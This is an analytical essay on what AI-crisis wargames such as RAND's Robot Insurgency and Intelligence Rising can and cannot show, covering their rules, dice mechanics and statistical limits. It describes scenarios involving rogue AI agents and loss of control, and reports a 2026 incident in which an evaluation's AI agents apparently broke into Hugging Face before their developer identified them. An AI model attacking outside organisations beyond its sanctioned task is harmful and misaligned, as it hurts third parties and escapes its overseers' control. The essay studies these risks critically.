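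Players in very different scenarios wanted to be better able to assess AI. Those in Two Moonshots wanted to verify technical claims about it, those in Robot Insurgency wanted to analyze the rogue agents quickly, and the Europeans wanted to evaluate FlowGPT without relying on its developer. Smith and colleagues plan to look for such patterns across scenarios. Because the futures differ, this is a more promising way to support a claim about robustness than running one scenario more times. However, the pattern is only evidence that players want this capability. That wish is almost bound to come up, because all the exercises use RAND's format, give players incomplete technical information, and then ask what was missing. To show that the capability helps, RAND would have to give it to some groups in each scenario and find out whether they did better.

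Organizations sometimes draw general lessons from a single session. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one held in Washington that April, about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Participants had to make sense of ambiguous intelligence, signs of foreign interference and hints that China had discovered AGI. The organizers concluded that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. One session can support that tentative conclusion, but it would be more useful to know which procedure broke down and when. One participant, Peter Huang, went further and said that no plan or manual existed for any of these contingencies. Someone with access to government files could check that claim.

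### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which simulates the race to build advanced AI. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and total almost 200 hours of play. Four teams represent two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, openly or in secret. The facilitator then works out the results of these moves, often with dice.

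"Radically transformative AI" is at the top of the game's technology tree and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Several teams often reach it in the same final turn. Each team then rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly.

The evidence is thinner than the number of games suggests. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the article with a fourth author. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. The fourth author, who had not facilitated, gave them their own forms to refresh their memories, asked each for a separate list of answers, then led a session in which they grouped the answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may push the story in particular directions and that their reflections are not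 independent, because they regularly compared notes.

Several of the findings follow at least partly from the rules:

- Companies usually outpaced the governments that were supposed to regulate them. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and each government had only two policy actions every two years.
- Nationalizing AI companies was easier for China than for the United States. When the American team tried it, facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts.
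- Elections distracted the American team. The game holds one every two turns and uses dice to decide the winner.

The rules may be realistic in each case, but readers learn nothing from 43 games played under them, whether they doubt the rules or already accept them.

Other findings depend more on players' choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deploying a radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Players did sometimes agree to pause research at an earlier stage. If 40 independent games had offered the choice to delay deployment, the upper limit on how often teams would take it in comparable games would be about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With only the 17 documented games, the limit would be about 16 percent.

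This is much stronger evidence about players than four runs can provide, and it is striking because many of them already worried about AI safety. It still does not transfer easily to real companies, because the teams had victory conditions to meet, usually made the choice in the last turn, and would not have to face the consequences. Designers could test how much the ending matters by telling some groups that play will continue for two more turns.

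The players' portrayal of China is weaker evidence. The facilitators saw the Chinese team take AI safety at least as seriously as the American one, and became more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. But most players came from Europe and the United States and were less comfortable playing China. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

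Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that good outcomes almost always require cooperation between competitors. Supporting this would require comparing groups with and without an agreement under the same conditions, with rules that do not already favor cooperation. In Intelligence Rising, teams chose whether to cooperate, the facilitators judged how much their efforts had improved safety, and the outcome usually still depended on a final dice roll. The facilitators say that running the game made them more afraid of a military conflict over AI. To the extent that the game contains their assumptions, this added fear partly reflects what they already believed.

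Players on government teams struggled to think of inventive regulations, which might reflect a real difficulty in governing AI or only the difficulty of inventing policy from scratch during a game. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. Comparing games with and without it might have helped to separate these explanations, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games with the policy tree out of their analysis. The comparison would have been rough because nobody had assigned groups to the two versions at random, but it would have been more informative than another dozen games under the old rules.

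In quite a few of the 43 games, the side that was losing the race to build a powerful AI attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The facilitators came to think that rivals need a treaty guaranteeing the loser's survival and form of government, and this idea may be the most valuable product of the games. The reasoning holds up outside the games, because a government that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to start a war over it. The main objection also holds up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves point out that it is hard to see what would make a country keep its promise once it has such a powerful AI. Arms control specialists can study that question without deciding how often real governments would attack.

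### When an assumption comes true

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in the real world, partly so that players would consider the possibility. To their dismay, the game's pace turned out to be closer to reality than their estimates.

Something similar happened with RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. On July 20, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible. In the scenario, too, about a week passes before anyone knows that AI agents carried out the attack.

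This does not validate the game. Smith and colleagues do not present the week as an estimate of how long attribution takes, and it may have been a convenient interval between turns. OpenAI also identified agents it had been running itself, whereas the game's investigators have to trace agents that nobody controls. A model in which developers recognize their own agents and one in which intelligence agencies track down a stranger's can both produce a week's delay, so observing one such delay cannot show which model is right.

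A detailed scenario is also likely to match some news by luck. If it contains 20 checkable assumptions, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of resembling a given incident by coincidence, the chance of at least one match is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). In a fair test, people would name the assumption in advance and count the misses too. The week's events are no evidence for the scenario's takeover of factories, or for the players' belief that they could not confront China and cooperate with it at the same time.

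The incident does affect the set of plausible futures. AI agents attacked an outside organization before their developer had identified them as the attackers, so nobody can rule out such a future as impossible. The incident also suggests that designers could vary who holds the evidence. Officials who depend on a company to discover and report what its own agents have done face a different problem from officials who can investigate for themselves. The European players were already worried about relying on developers for information.

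### What the organizers set out to do

Most of these games were not meant to show that a strategy is robust. Girven describes the goal of RAND's exercises as preparedness, not prediction. Shamir and colleagues wanted to help senior officials engage practically with the risks of AI. Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game, meant to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Huang valued the Washington session as a starting point for thinking about future crises.

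Finding problems requires much less evidence than testing strategies does. If a player asks who has the authority to disconnect a private data center and nobody in the room knows, the organizers need to ask a lawyer rather than complete eight balanced runs. The game is useful if the question is real and someone later answers it. By that standard, the requests for trusted communications, an agreed crisis threshold and a back channel to Beijing are worthwhile results, even if the games don't show how well these measures would work.

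Games meant to prepare people should be judged by whether players respond better in a later crisis. There is little published evidence on this. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw players change their minds considerably about how fast AI might transform the world, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study that uses surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence more rigorously. But a changed view is not necessarily a better one, as Sam Nunn's reaction to Dark Winter showed.

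Some of the stated aims go further. RAND also says that its games help people "test strategies", and Girven hopes they will help organizations design interventions that "hold up under uncertainty". Both claims are about how strategies perform in different futures, so repeated runs of a single future cannot support them.

Playing only one future has a drawback even when the game is used for preparation. Everyone who plays Robot Insurgency suspects several attackers at first and then learns that a rogue AI was responsible. Officials who remember the experience vividly might be too quick to reach the same conclusion when a foreign government attacks. RAND could avoid this by writing two or three alternative second turns, with China or terrorists responsible in some of them, and choosing one at random for each group. Players would get better practice at handling uncertainty, and analysts could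 begin to learn which no-regret actions still look wise when someone else is responsible.
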